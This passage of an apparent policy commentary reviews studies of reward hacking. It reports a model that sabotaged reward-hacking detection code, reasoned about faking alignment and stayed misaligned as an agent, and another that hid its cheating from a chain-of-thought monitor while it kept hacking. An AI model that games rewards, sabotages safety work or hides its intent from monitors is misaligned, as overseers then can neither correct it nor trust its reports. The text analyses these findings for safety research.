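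The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

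The researchers also found that when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to hack but mostly did not develop the wider misalignment. This suggests that how hacking generalises depends partly on whether the model learns it as permitted behaviour or as rule-breaking.

The study provides little information about how often this happens in normal training, because the team supplied knowledge of the hacks and picked vulnerable environments. It does show that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment in a fairly realistic setting. The February 2026 report's section on loss of control does not discuss this result. Box 2.5 presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as alternative routes to misalignment, whereas in this study the model seems to have learned something from a flawed reward and then generalised it much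 too broadly. The January 2025 phrase "little evidence" was fair when Bengio wrote it, but it needed updating by the second edition, and the writers dropped it without replacing it.

The February 2026 report did better on concealment. It warned that penalising models for evading oversight can teach them to evade the monitor instead of doing what developers want. Baker and colleagues had already shown this at OpenAI. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to hide its intent and kept reward hacking.

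A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But the result is only about whether a model reveals its cheating, not how common cheating is across the industry or whether cheating makes models misbehave elsewhere.
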